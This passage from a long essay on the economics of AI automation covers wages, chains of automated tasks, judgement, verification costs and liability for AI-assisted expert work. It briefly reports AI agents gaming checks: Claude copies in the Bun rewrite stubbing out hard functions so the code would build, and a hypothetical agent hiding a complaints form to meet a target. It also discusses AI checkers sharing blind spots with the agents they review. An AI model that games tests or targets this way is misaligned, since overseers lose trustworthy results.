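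Even if experts' pay rises, firms may need fewer of them. Suppose each worker produces A times as much and the price falls in the same proportion. If the elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy A^ε times as much, so firms need A^ε ÷ A, or A^(ε − 1), times as many workers.

In the four-task example, automating the first task made A equal to 2.37. Employment then falls to 0.65 times its old level if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises to 1.54 times its old level if it is 1.5.

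In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. Gans uses the remark to ask when that remaining tenth becomes a better job and when it only becomes a smaller one. If workers spend the whole day on it, each produces ten times as much, and customers have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers would buy only about three times as much, and two-thirds of the workers would lose their jobs.

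Economists seldom know which elasticity of demand to use. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Trammell (2026) complain of a lack of data on consumers' elasticities. Prices may also fall by less than the productivity gain would allow, because firms keep some of the savings. If productivity rose 2.37 times but the price fell by only 30 per cent, employment would drop to about 72 per cent of its old level even with an elasticity of 1.5.

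A further difficulty is that the gains in the O-ring model are in quality, and a patient whose operation goes better does not buy a second one. Gans points out that a better service may attract people who had gone without it, but it may take years for enough of them to appear.

### Who joins the pieces together

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that integration will stay with people, as supporters of the human-in-the-loop model expect it to. The paper treats production as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If she asks an AI for the report, it can also fetch the data and build the analysis, and she reads only the draft. Demirer and colleagues call such an unbroken run of machine steps a chain. Inside the chain,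 the AI passes each result to the next step, so it also does the integration.

She checks a chain once per attempt, however long it is, so an extra step adds no checking to each attempt but makes failure more likely. Suppose she needs ten minutes to check a report, and the AI gets both the analysis and the draft right 80 per cent of the time. On average she checks 1.25 reports before she gets a good one, which takes 12.5 minutes. If the AI also fetches the data, and gets that right 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 72 per cent of the time and her checking takes 13.9 minutes on average.

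Handing over the data step thus costs her only 1.4 minutes, and she should do it even if she could fetch the data herself in five. Yet if she asked the AI for the data alone and had to spend eight minutes checking each attempt, that would take her about nine minutes, and she would do better to fetch it by hand. She can lose a step she is better at because its neighbours have gone to the machine. (The example assumes that she recognises every bad report, which real reviewers do not.)

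People keep more of the work when the steps that AI does well are scattered among steps that it does badly. AI can do a lecturer's background research, slides and examples as one block of preparation. A tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student, so handing it to AI saves less. Even so, Demirer and colleagues expect that AI could take over tutoring all at once when it can handle the whole session.

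To test the theory, they combined official task descriptions, human ratings of what AI can do and data on how people use Anthropic's models. They used a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in order. As the theory predicts, the tasks that people gave to AI tended to come one after another. Among occupations with the same share of tasks exposed to AI, people used AI for fewer of those tasks where they were more scattered. When similar tasks appeared in different occupations, people were also more likely to give them to AI where they gave it the neighbouring tasks too. These results depend on how accurately the GPT model reproduced the order in which people work, and they show a correlation rather than what happens when a firm starts using AI for a chain of tasks.

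In the longer run, firms can redesign jobs. A firm that divides work among specialists loses time whenever one of them hands it to another. Once AI does most of the steps, the firm may prefer to employ one person, possibly less skilled, to oversee the whole chain of steps. Better AI may change jobs little until longer chains become worthwhile, and then change them abruptly. *Workflows and Automation* offers another explanation for such abrupt changes. People often keep doing tasks that AI could do because the practice makes them better at the tasks it cannot do. Automating the first few tasks linked in this way therefore adds little to output, and automating the rest adds more.

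### How firms redraw jobs

Gans models task bundling, or how firms divide tasks into jobs. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who gives simple tasks to an expert pays expert wages for simple work. But when work is split between people, whoever takes over has to reconstruct what the previous person knew. Firms set the boundaries between jobs by weighing the wasted wages against this extra work.

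AI can split jobs or widen them. The job around a machine tends to split if the machine has standard inputs and outputs, but if running it takes knowledge of the case, the job of the person with that knowledge may widen. Firms may also rearrange jobs without automating anything. For instance, work becomes easier to hand over when AI can brief a newcomer on a client's history.

In a hypothetical firm, an engineer costs $100 an hour and an assistant costs $40. The assistant spends ten hours a week preparing data, and the engineer spends two hours explaining what she needs, so the work costs $600. An AI tool can now prepare the data, but only someone who knows the plant can steer it, which takes three hours of the engineer's time and costs $300. The firm gives the task to the engineer, who may take this as proof that the human-in-the-loop model works. The assistant loses her job and perhaps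 her route to becoming an engineer. In Gans's model, too, a top job can survive at the expense of the one below it.

Employers may start paying the experts who keep their jobs for something new. Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors, while technical staff handle quality assurance. When AI starts to read the images, the hospital might add oversight of the AI to the radiologist's job, or it might give that task to a specialist and have the radiologist concentrate on advice. According to an earlier summary of his bundling paper, a skill that had no effect on the old wage can become the main part of the new one, while the skill that supported the old wage no longer contributes to it.

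### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

Software engineers already supervise very long chains of AI work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

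Some copies of Claude wrote code, and others had instructions to find reasons it would fail. When the combined code produced about 16,000 errors, Claude fixed them. Claude therefore did much of the integration as well as the drafting.

Sumner decided to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express features of the old language in the new one. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. He then mostly watched for problems. When copies of Claude interfered with one another's work, he had their instructions changed. When they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins so that the code would build, he told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. Before accepting the result, he made sure that the tests were really running. These tasks were a tiny part of the total work, but as the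 O-ring model would suggest, a mistake in any of them could have spoiled a million lines of code.

Few projects are as easy to check as this one, because the new program had to behave just like the old one and Bun already had tests that made more than a million separate checks. Even so, 19 known faults got through, all of which have since been fixed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. But the rewrite has been put to practical use, since Willison (2026) found the new version running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool.

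The rewrite also shows how the employment formula can overestimate employment. Three engineers work roughly 690 days a year in total, about 63 times Sumner's 11 days. But the AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the total cost of the job fell from $750,000 to about $177,000, a little over fourfold. For such projects to employ as many engineers as before, customers would have to order 63 times as many in response to a fourfold price cut, which would require an elasticity of nearly 3. The comparison leaves out the team's later repairs and security reviews, so the true gap is smaller. Nobody lost work, because the realistic alternative was not to rewrite Bun at all.

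Using AI for everyday software maintenance has left people with more code to review. In May 2025, Microsoft began trying GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the .NET runtime, which has millions of lines of code and supports many other programs. According to daily.dev's *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet runtime*, the team accepted 535 of the agent's 878 proposed changes. The agent succeeded in about 85 per cent of clean-up tasks but only 55 per cent of attempts to make the software faster, and it struggled with decisions about the software's overall design. Reviewing code replaced writing it as the bottleneck. Today's agents are stronger, but faster agents make this bottleneck worse unless reviewing speeds up too.

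### Pay when computers can do all essential work

So far, the last task left to a person has kept its value because machines could not do it well enough. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what happens when no such task remains. He assumes that computing power will keep growing and that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of it. Even then, it may be cheaper to leave some of the work to people.

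Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions, and his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, design and the work of judges. In the long run, computers do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit the rest of the economy. People can still do bottleneck work alongside computers, and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

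People can't earn more in either kind of work than it would cost to replace them with computing power. If $40,000 of computing can do a year of an engineer's work, nobody will pay her $100,000 for it, however essential it is. In the four-task job, the cost of renting the machine set the same limit once the machine could match the worker. Supplementary work that hasn't been automated pays less than the limit, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

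This does not make workers as a group poorer. Restrepo imagines moving a small, representative group of them to a zone without AI, where they produce as much as before. If their combined wages in the AI economy were worth less than this output, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before AI. The argument applies to workers as a group, not to any single profession, and it can fail if people and computers compete for other scarce resources, such as land and energy. Even so, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, because nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computing power.

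By Restrepo's figures, this limit is far off for the whole economy. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. But one profession can reach its limit much sooner, because a program may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

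How experts fare as automation advances depends on what limits it. Wages adjust gradually if computing power is scarce, but move in jumps if it is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to learn each task. People whose work AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium, but they lose it when AI learns the last of their tasks, because they have no other task to move to. *The economics of transformative AI* attributes a similar view to the economist Anton Korinek, who expects automation to help wages up to a threshold, after which they suddenly collapse.

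Wages can also fall earlier, when AI takes over a task but does it only slightly more cheaply than people. Workers then lose the task and gain little from higher productivity. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) concludes that automation could be good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them.

Restrepo's results depend on his premise that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, and he sets no date for this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* supports the premise. It notes that economists once expected machines to do only routine work, and that machines have since passed that limit. It recommends assuming that machines will gradually take over more tasks, in an order nobody can predict. Restrepo lists decision-making among the bottlenecks that computers eventually take on,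 so people who expect judgement to be an exception need a reason to think that a limit at judgement will last longer than the limit at routine work did.

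## Judgement and checking as scarce inputs

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) give the best-known reason to expect that limit to last. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, they describe AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. If machines predict and people still have to judge what each outcome is worth, cheaper prediction could make judgement more valuable.

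### A decision about a worn motor

Suppose a factory motor shows signs of wear, and an engineer can either replace it now or run it until the planned shutdown next month. Replacing it now costs $20,000, mostly in lost production. Running it costs nothing extra if it lasts and $100,000 if it breaks down. An AI tool estimates a 30 per cent chance of a breakdown, so the expected cost of running the motor is $30,000, and she should replace it.

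Now suppose the plant has enough finished stock to keep customers supplied during repairs, so a breakdown would cost only $50,000. The expected cost of running the motor drops to $15,000, and she should wait. The tool's prediction is the same in both cases, but the right choice changes because the payoffs do. The engineer has to work out those payoffs herself.

If the tool improves until it can predict with certainty whether a motor will last, she can run seven motors in ten at no cost and replace the other three. In the original case, where a breakdown costs $100,000, she used to replace every motor in this condition, so her average cost per motor falls from $20,000 to $6,000. Agrawal and colleagues see this as how better prediction raises productivity, by letting people make decisions that were previously too risky.

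Better prediction doesn't make all judgement more valuable. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a person may notice a hidden opportunity or a hidden cost in the risky action. The engineer might remember that the plant will earn a $30,000 bonus for a rush order if the motor lasts the month, or realise that a worn motor will spoil $30,000 worth of product even if it lasts. The table shows how much each insight saves on average when a breakdown costs $100,000.

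| What the engineer notices | Value without the tool | Value with a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|
| A $30,000 bonus if the motor lasts | $11,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 of spoiled product even if it lasts | $0 | $7,000 |

Without the tool, she would normally replace the motor. Remembering the bonus changes her mind, because the bonus cuts the expected cost of running the motor to $9,000. With a perfect tool, she would run every motor that is going to last, so the plant would collect the bonus whether or not she had thought of it. Remembering the spoiled product, by contrast, helps only when she has the tool. Without it, she would replace the motor anyway. With it, remembering stops her from following the tool's advice to run the motor in the 70 per cent of cases where it would last, which saves $10,000 each time.

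In this example, better prediction therefore benefits people who can find reasons for caution and hurts those who can find reasons to be bold. An expert who says her job is "mostly judgement" would need to know which kind she supplies to tell whether better prediction helps her.

Judgement also takes time, because somebody has to think through the payoffs in every situation that might arise. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, find that prediction and judgement complement each other as long as judgement is not too difficult. When there are very many possible situations, the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction lets a machine make the decision itself. At the original costs, the engineer should replace a motor whenever its chance of breaking down is above 20 per cent. Once she has written this rule down, the tool can apply it to every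 similar motor. The company then pays only once for judgement that guides thousands of decisions.

### When the tool also carries out the work

AI now writes reports and draws up designs in addition to making predictions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) extend their theory to such tools in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They divide a worker's ability into three parts. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out an improvement, for example by doing the calculations for a new design. Opportunity judgement is the ability to see that something could be better. Payoff judgement is the ability to turn a result into the right action, as when a doctor knows which treatment a diagnosis calls for.

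In the simplest version, a designer works in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ (gamma), and when she spots none, she stops. If each improvement is worth M after subtracting the cost of her effort, the expected value of her work is

M × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose designers keep making improvements until they fail to spot another. A designer who spots one half the time makes one improvement on average, while a designer who does so 80 per cent of the time makes four. If a tool raises the value of each improvement, M, from $100 to $150, the first designer gains $50 and the second gains $200. Opportunity judgement, the ability to spot improvements, always complements the tool because people who see more to improve have more uses for it.

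Implementation skill has the opposite effect, so the people who have the most of it gain least from the tool. The tool does a fixed amount of skilled work. Someone half as skilled as her colleague would need twice the effort to do that work by hand, so the tool saves her twice as much effort.

An AI tool can be worth more or less to people with good payoff judgement than to people without it. Suppose that treating a correctly diagnosed patient is worth 100 and treating a wrongly diagnosed one is worth minus 40. If AI raises the accuracy of diagnosis from 70 to 90 per cent, the average value of a treatment rises from 58 to 86. A doctor who knows a treatment for three-quarters of the conditions she sees gains 21 per patient, while one who knows a treatment for only a quarter gains 7, so the tool and payoff judgement are complements here. But tools also lead people to put in less effort. In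 some kinds of work, people may cut back so far that the work is more likely to fail, and still prefer this because they save so much effort. The tool is then worth less to people with good payoff judgement than to people without it.

Agrawal and colleagues expect a tool to narrow pay differences at first, if workers differ widely in skill, and to widen them later as opportunity judgement becomes the main difference between workers. They admit that few studies measure skill and judgement separately. The closest they found is an experiment in which Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation, which could mean that they had more judgement for the tool to amplify.

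Full automation requires somebody to specify the judgement in advance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore think better tools may make full automation less likely, because flexible human judgement becomes more valuable as the tools improve.

### When agents produce more than people can check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, doubt that judgement will stay with people. They expect AI agents to find opportunities on their own and work out the best action by simulating its consequences. In their theory, verification stays scarce because a person's time does not grow with the number of agents she oversees. If a check takes ten minutes, one reviewer can do 48 in an eight-hour day, so a hundred agents that each finish ten pieces of work a day would need 21 reviewers.

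They compare two costs for every task:

- Cost of automating = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- Cost of verifying = the expert's wage × the time until errors show ÷ the expert's experience

A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn that he backed the wrong company. Someone has to answer for the investment in the meantime, so Catalini and colleagues count the wait as part of the cost of verifying it. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can foresee how work will turn out. But experienced reviewers also charge more. If one reviewer has twice the experience of another and charges three times as much, her checks cost 50 per cent more.

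Suppose a person does a task for $100, an agent would cost $400, and checking the agent's work would cost $150. If computing power doubles every year, the agent's cost falls to $50 after three years, but the check still costs $150. A firm that will pay no more than $120 for the check has to either do without the agent or use its work unchecked.

Comparing the two costs produces four regimes of work. The table divides an imaginary economy of 100 tasks among them.

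| Regime | Is an agent cheaper than a person? | Can people afford to check? | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | A short program with good tests | 40 |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | A twenty-year investment plan | 20 |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe | 10 |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | Choosing an heir to run a family firm | 30 |

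Agents can cheaply do 60 of these tasks, and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here ten tasks, the measurability gap, and they expect it to widen as computing power grows. The gap understates the risk in this example, because 20 tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. It could even be zero while agents did a lot of unchecked work, if people could afford to check many tasks that agents cannot do.

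Catalini and colleagues expect pay for work to fall towards the cost of computing if a machine can measure whether the work is good, no matter how prestigious it is or how long people trained to do it. In their theory, experts do better if they can check what no metric captures or are willing to take on the liability for a machine's output.

Firms may also use agents without checking their work. Suppose that skipping a $150 check lets through one serious fault in every 50 pieces of work, and that each fault does $10,000 of damage, an average of $200 per piece. If the firm bears only a quarter of the damage, skipping the check leaves it $100 better off per piece and everybody else $150 worse off in total. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. They mean agents that meet their target but miss its purpose, as when an agent told to reduce complaints makes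 the complaints form hard to find. Such work uses real resources and raises recorded activity without making anyone better off. If enough of it accumulates, the result is what they call a "Hollow Economy".

Their production formula counts an agent's work as useful only if people can afford to verify it, which is too strict. Companies that publish raw machine translation have stopped paying people to check it, and their customers can mostly still read the text. Unchecked work can be right, and firms learn from experience how often it is.

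Catalini and colleagues have also not fitted their model's formulas to what firms spend on agents and on checking, so the model cannot be used to estimate how wide the gap is or when it will matter. Their forecast that AI will transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months does not come from the formulas. They come close to assuming that the gap will widen, since computing power lowers the cost of automating in their formulas but not the cost of verifying. Tools that reveal errors sooner would narrow the gap, and they urge firms and governments to invest in such tools.

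### Evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's November test supports the idea that judgement is still scarce, since no model met the staff standard on any task. Hong found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closer than any model had in October, meeting about 82 per cent of the criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. These are largely failures of opportunity judgement. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a reviewer.

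A failure of judgement can be easy to see when there is a good human version to compare. In October, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model included so much information that the graph was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. Without the designer's version, a busy manager might have accepted the model's. Hong and colleagues note that such drafts can help, but that a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

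AI's mistakes may be getting harder to find. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A junior employee can look up a suspicious citation, but only someone who knows the field can see that a fluent, accurate report has missed the point.

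Other evidence from 2026 counts against the two theories, or at least against the comfort experts take from them. AI systems have become about as good as professionals at forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

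Agrawal and colleagues could rightly reply that forecasting is prediction, which they expected to become cheap. But much of what professionals call judgement is prediction too. A doctor who senses that a patient is about to get worse is making a forecast, and so is a lawyer who senses that a judge will reject an argument. Strictly speaking, judgement is only the part that remains once the odds are known, and it may fill much less of an expert's day than the everyday use of the word implies.

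Checking can be automated too, as in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof to know that the reasoning is sound. According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, the new Claude model built a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. For most of history, only a few specialists could have checked a proof that difficult, and they would have needed months.

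Experts have kept a smaller part of the job. An OpenAI model produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and the written version runs to 1,147 pages. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the computer-checked version. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but judging whether those definitions describe what physicists mean by the theory takes knowledge of the physics. Experts still have to read a page of definitions closely, but that is far less work than reading a thousand pages of argument.

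Catalini and colleagues deal with such cases by counting any check a machine can carry out, such as running a software test, as ordinary execution rather than verification. This keeps the theory consistent, but it makes the scarcity of human verification partly a matter of definition. Whatever machines learn to check drops out of the category, and what remains is scarce because machines cannot do it yet. The theory includes no estimate of how fast the category is shrinking, which experts who check work for a living need to know.

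OpenAI's figures for its own research give a rough idea of how fast agents are improving. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents could not finish unaided fell from 77 per cent in March to 54 per cent in October, a relative drop of about 30 per cent. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the unfinished share fell by about a quarter. If the two-to-four-hour share kept shrinking at the same rate, it would halve roughly every 14 months. The decline could slow, since the tasks that agents still fail may be the hardest, or speed up, since the models are improving quickly.

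An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time creates a lot of checking work, because somebody has to find the good results. This demand may not last, as people who correct machine translation have found. Suppose that a check costs $150 and catches every failure, and that each undetected failure would cost the firm $1,000. Checking is worth the expense only while more than 15 per cent of the results are failures, so once the failure rate drops below that, the firm saves money by dropping the reviewers.

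The cost of running agents still matters, at least in the most demanding work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Few researchers earn that much in a day. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of automation to become negligible, but for such work it has not yet done so, and a firm has reason to employ someone who can tell which experiments are worth the money.

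### Whether AI can judge and check its own work

The main objection to both theories is that AI may take over judging and checking too. It already does some of both. In the rewrite of Bun, copies of Claude reviewed code that other copies had written, and one engineer oversaw them all. If AI reviews code well enough, it can take over the expert reviewer's work as it took over the work of writing the code.

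Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers give false confidence, because a model and its checker learned from similar data and tend to have the same blind spots. If an agent gets 10 per cent of its work wrong, a checker that misses a fifth of the errors leaves 2 per cent of the work wrong. If the checker has the same blind spots as the agent and misses four-fifths of the errors, 8 per cent stays wrong, and the firm may still believe the figure is 2 per cent. Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps, because they all miss the same errors.

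The logic is sound, but the size of the problem is uncertain. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since a model could favour its own style and still notice its own errors. Firms can also reduce shared blind spots by using a checker from another company or running tests that don't depend on any model's opinion. People share blind spots too, especially when they trained in the same profession. A firm choosing between a human reviewer and a second AI needs to know which catches more of the remaining faults for the same money, and human reviewers have a mixed record in experiments.

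Others reply that only people can set the goals. OpenAI reports that people choose what to research and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep settling conflicts between values that no metric captures. Even if an AI system learns to predict accurately what somebody would choose, that does not give it the right to choose for them.

This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, but a weaker one for expecting experts to stay numerous or well paid. One director can set the goals for hundreds of AI agents, and the people whose goals matter most are often not experts. A patient needs no medical training to decide how much pain he would accept for another year of life. He does need somebody to tell him which treatments exist and what each is likely to do, but a doctor who does only this is providing information and prediction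 rather than judgement.

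## Who answers for the work, and what that is worth

A patient whose treatment goes wrong can sue her doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence, but nobody can do either to a language model. Many professionals expect accountability to outlast the rest of their work, because customers and courts will want a person to answer for the result even if a machine produced it. But employers may not need that person to be skilled.

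### Where the demand comes from

Licensing creates the most direct demand. If the law reserves a task for licence holders, a firm has to hire one however well its software performs. Airlines, for example, must put two pilots in the cockpit of a passenger jet. A licence certifies that its holder had the skill when she qualified, but her pay afterwards depends partly on how few people hold a licence. If AI took over most of the skilled work, the firm would still have to pay a licence holder until lawmakers changed the rule. They can weaken the rule without abolishing it, as American states did when they opened part of doctors' work to nurse practitioners.

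Some rules require a named person to sign each piece of work. Physicians sign scan reports, and under Rule 11 of the American federal courts, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it even if a research tool supplied the error, as Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, explains. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that also requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist. Such rules guarantee work for someone qualified, but they reward skill only if the signatory faces consequences for signing something wrong. Unless the rules also limit how much one person may sign, a few people can sign all of an industry's work.

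Malpractice law makes professionals pay for careless work, so it rewards skill if skilled people face fewer claims. Product liability instead makes the manufacturer of a defective tool pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from a standard principle in the economics of accident law, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Current law does badly with AI by that standard. Product-liability claims against the provider of a defective model are hard to bring, while the supervisor who approves the last step can be held liable even for an error in a component somebody else designed. If courts made AI companies pay more often, those companies would have more reason to hire people who test systems, and their customers would have less reason to hire people who check outputs.

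Insurers can protect the reviewer's job or make it unnecessary. A malpractice insurer that refuses to cover unreviewed AI output forces its clients to keep a reviewer, though it has reason to insist on a good one only if good reviewers reduce claims. But Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to sell AI work together with cover for its failures. The customer would pay for each use, plus a higher premium for tasks that are harder to verify. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has already put its agents through simulated attacks so that outside insurers would cover them. A customer with such cover can be compensated for damage even if no professional has signed off on the work.

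Clients may want somebody to hold responsible even when no rule requires it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that AI has made persuasive expert work so cheap to produce that it no longer shows a client much about its author. A promise to pay if the work turns out badly can still help a client tell good advisers from poor ones. Suppose a good adviser gets 2 per cent of her reports wrong and a poor one gets 20 per cent wrong. Promising $10,000 for every bad report costs the good adviser $200 per report on average and the poor one $2,000. If clients will pay $1,000 extra for a report with this promise, only the good adviser gains by making it.

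Clients who pay for such promises are paying for skill, if courts enforce the promises. But the adviser also needs enough money to make the promise credible, which favours large firms over individuals. An AI company with a reliable system could make the same promise. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

### What a reviewer saves

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 1 per cent of cases, and one error in ten leads to a claim of $300,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $300,000, or $300 a case. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves the firm $150 a case, or $900 an hour if she reviews six cases an hour. As the system makes fewer errors, she saves the firm less, even if she works just as fast and still catches half of them.

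| AI's error rate | Expected loss per case without review | Saving per hour of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 | $900 |
| 0.5% | $150 | $450 |
| 0.1% | $30 | $90 |
| 0.01% | $3 | $9 |

The saving is the most the firm would pay her. If plenty of people can do the review, competition keeps her pay far below $900, and she may not notice the first improvements. If she costs the firm $150 an hour, she is worth employing until the error rate drops below one case in 600.

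Larger claims would keep her in work for longer. If each claim were for $3 million, she would still save $900 an hour at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, so reviewers should keep their jobs longest where a single failure can ruin a firm. The firm doesn't count the nine in ten errors that never lead to a claim, though some of them may have hurt somebody.

The firm can make an expensive reviewer work faster instead of dismissing her. Suppose that at the 0.1 per cent error rate she approves 60 cases an hour and catches only a tenth of the errors. Her review then saves $3 a case instead of $15, but her time costs $2.50 a case instead of $25. The firm gains 50 cents a case from the hurried review, whereas it would lose $10 a case from the careful one. A firm that considers only its own costs will therefore choose the hurried review, even though it catches fewer errors.

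She also answers for far more cases. At 1,500 hours of review a year, she used to sign 9,000 cases containing 90 errors. She caught 45, and four or five of the rest led to claims. Now she signs 90,000 cases, also containing 90 errors, and catches nine. About eight of the 81 she misses lead to claims. The system has become ten times as reliable, yet nearly twice as many claims involve cases she signed. A firm with 900,000 cases a year now needs ten reviewers instead of a hundred. Each of the ten may be able to demand higher pay if she bears some of the liability herself, but not if her employer covers it.

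Some experts doubt that the public would accept this. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a focus group of software architects who agreed that a human must always be accountable. One added that "a single person on a huge system will not be accepted". The group suggested that either the AI vendor could pay for any damage or the company could employ enough staff to oversee the system. Only the second option would keep many architects in work. Lawmakers could require such staffing by capping the number of cases one person may sign, which would protect jobs however good the AI became.

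### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a danger for people in the hurried reviewer's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of its examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them.

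Elish expected self-driving cars to create more such cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed its system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to do so. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before impact.

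Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reports that with that braking on, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations by Volvo. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. Their chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

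The case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez had some control over what happened. At 45 miles an hour, the car travelled about 370 feet in those 5.6 seconds, and a driver watching the road might well have stopped or at least slowed down. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. The investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter complacency among people who monitor automation. Only Vasquez has a criminal record for the death, although she and Uber both contributed to it.

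Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses when technicians entered certain commands quickly, while its display showed that it had not delivered the dose. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault.

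*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes moral crumple zones, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, from responsibility gaps, in which the law finds nobody liable. An expert hired into a crumple zone may not see that risk when taking the job. Where there is a responsibility gap, the job may not exist, because a firm that nobody can hold liable has less reason to hire someone to answer for its systems.

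### Lawyers who filed invented cases

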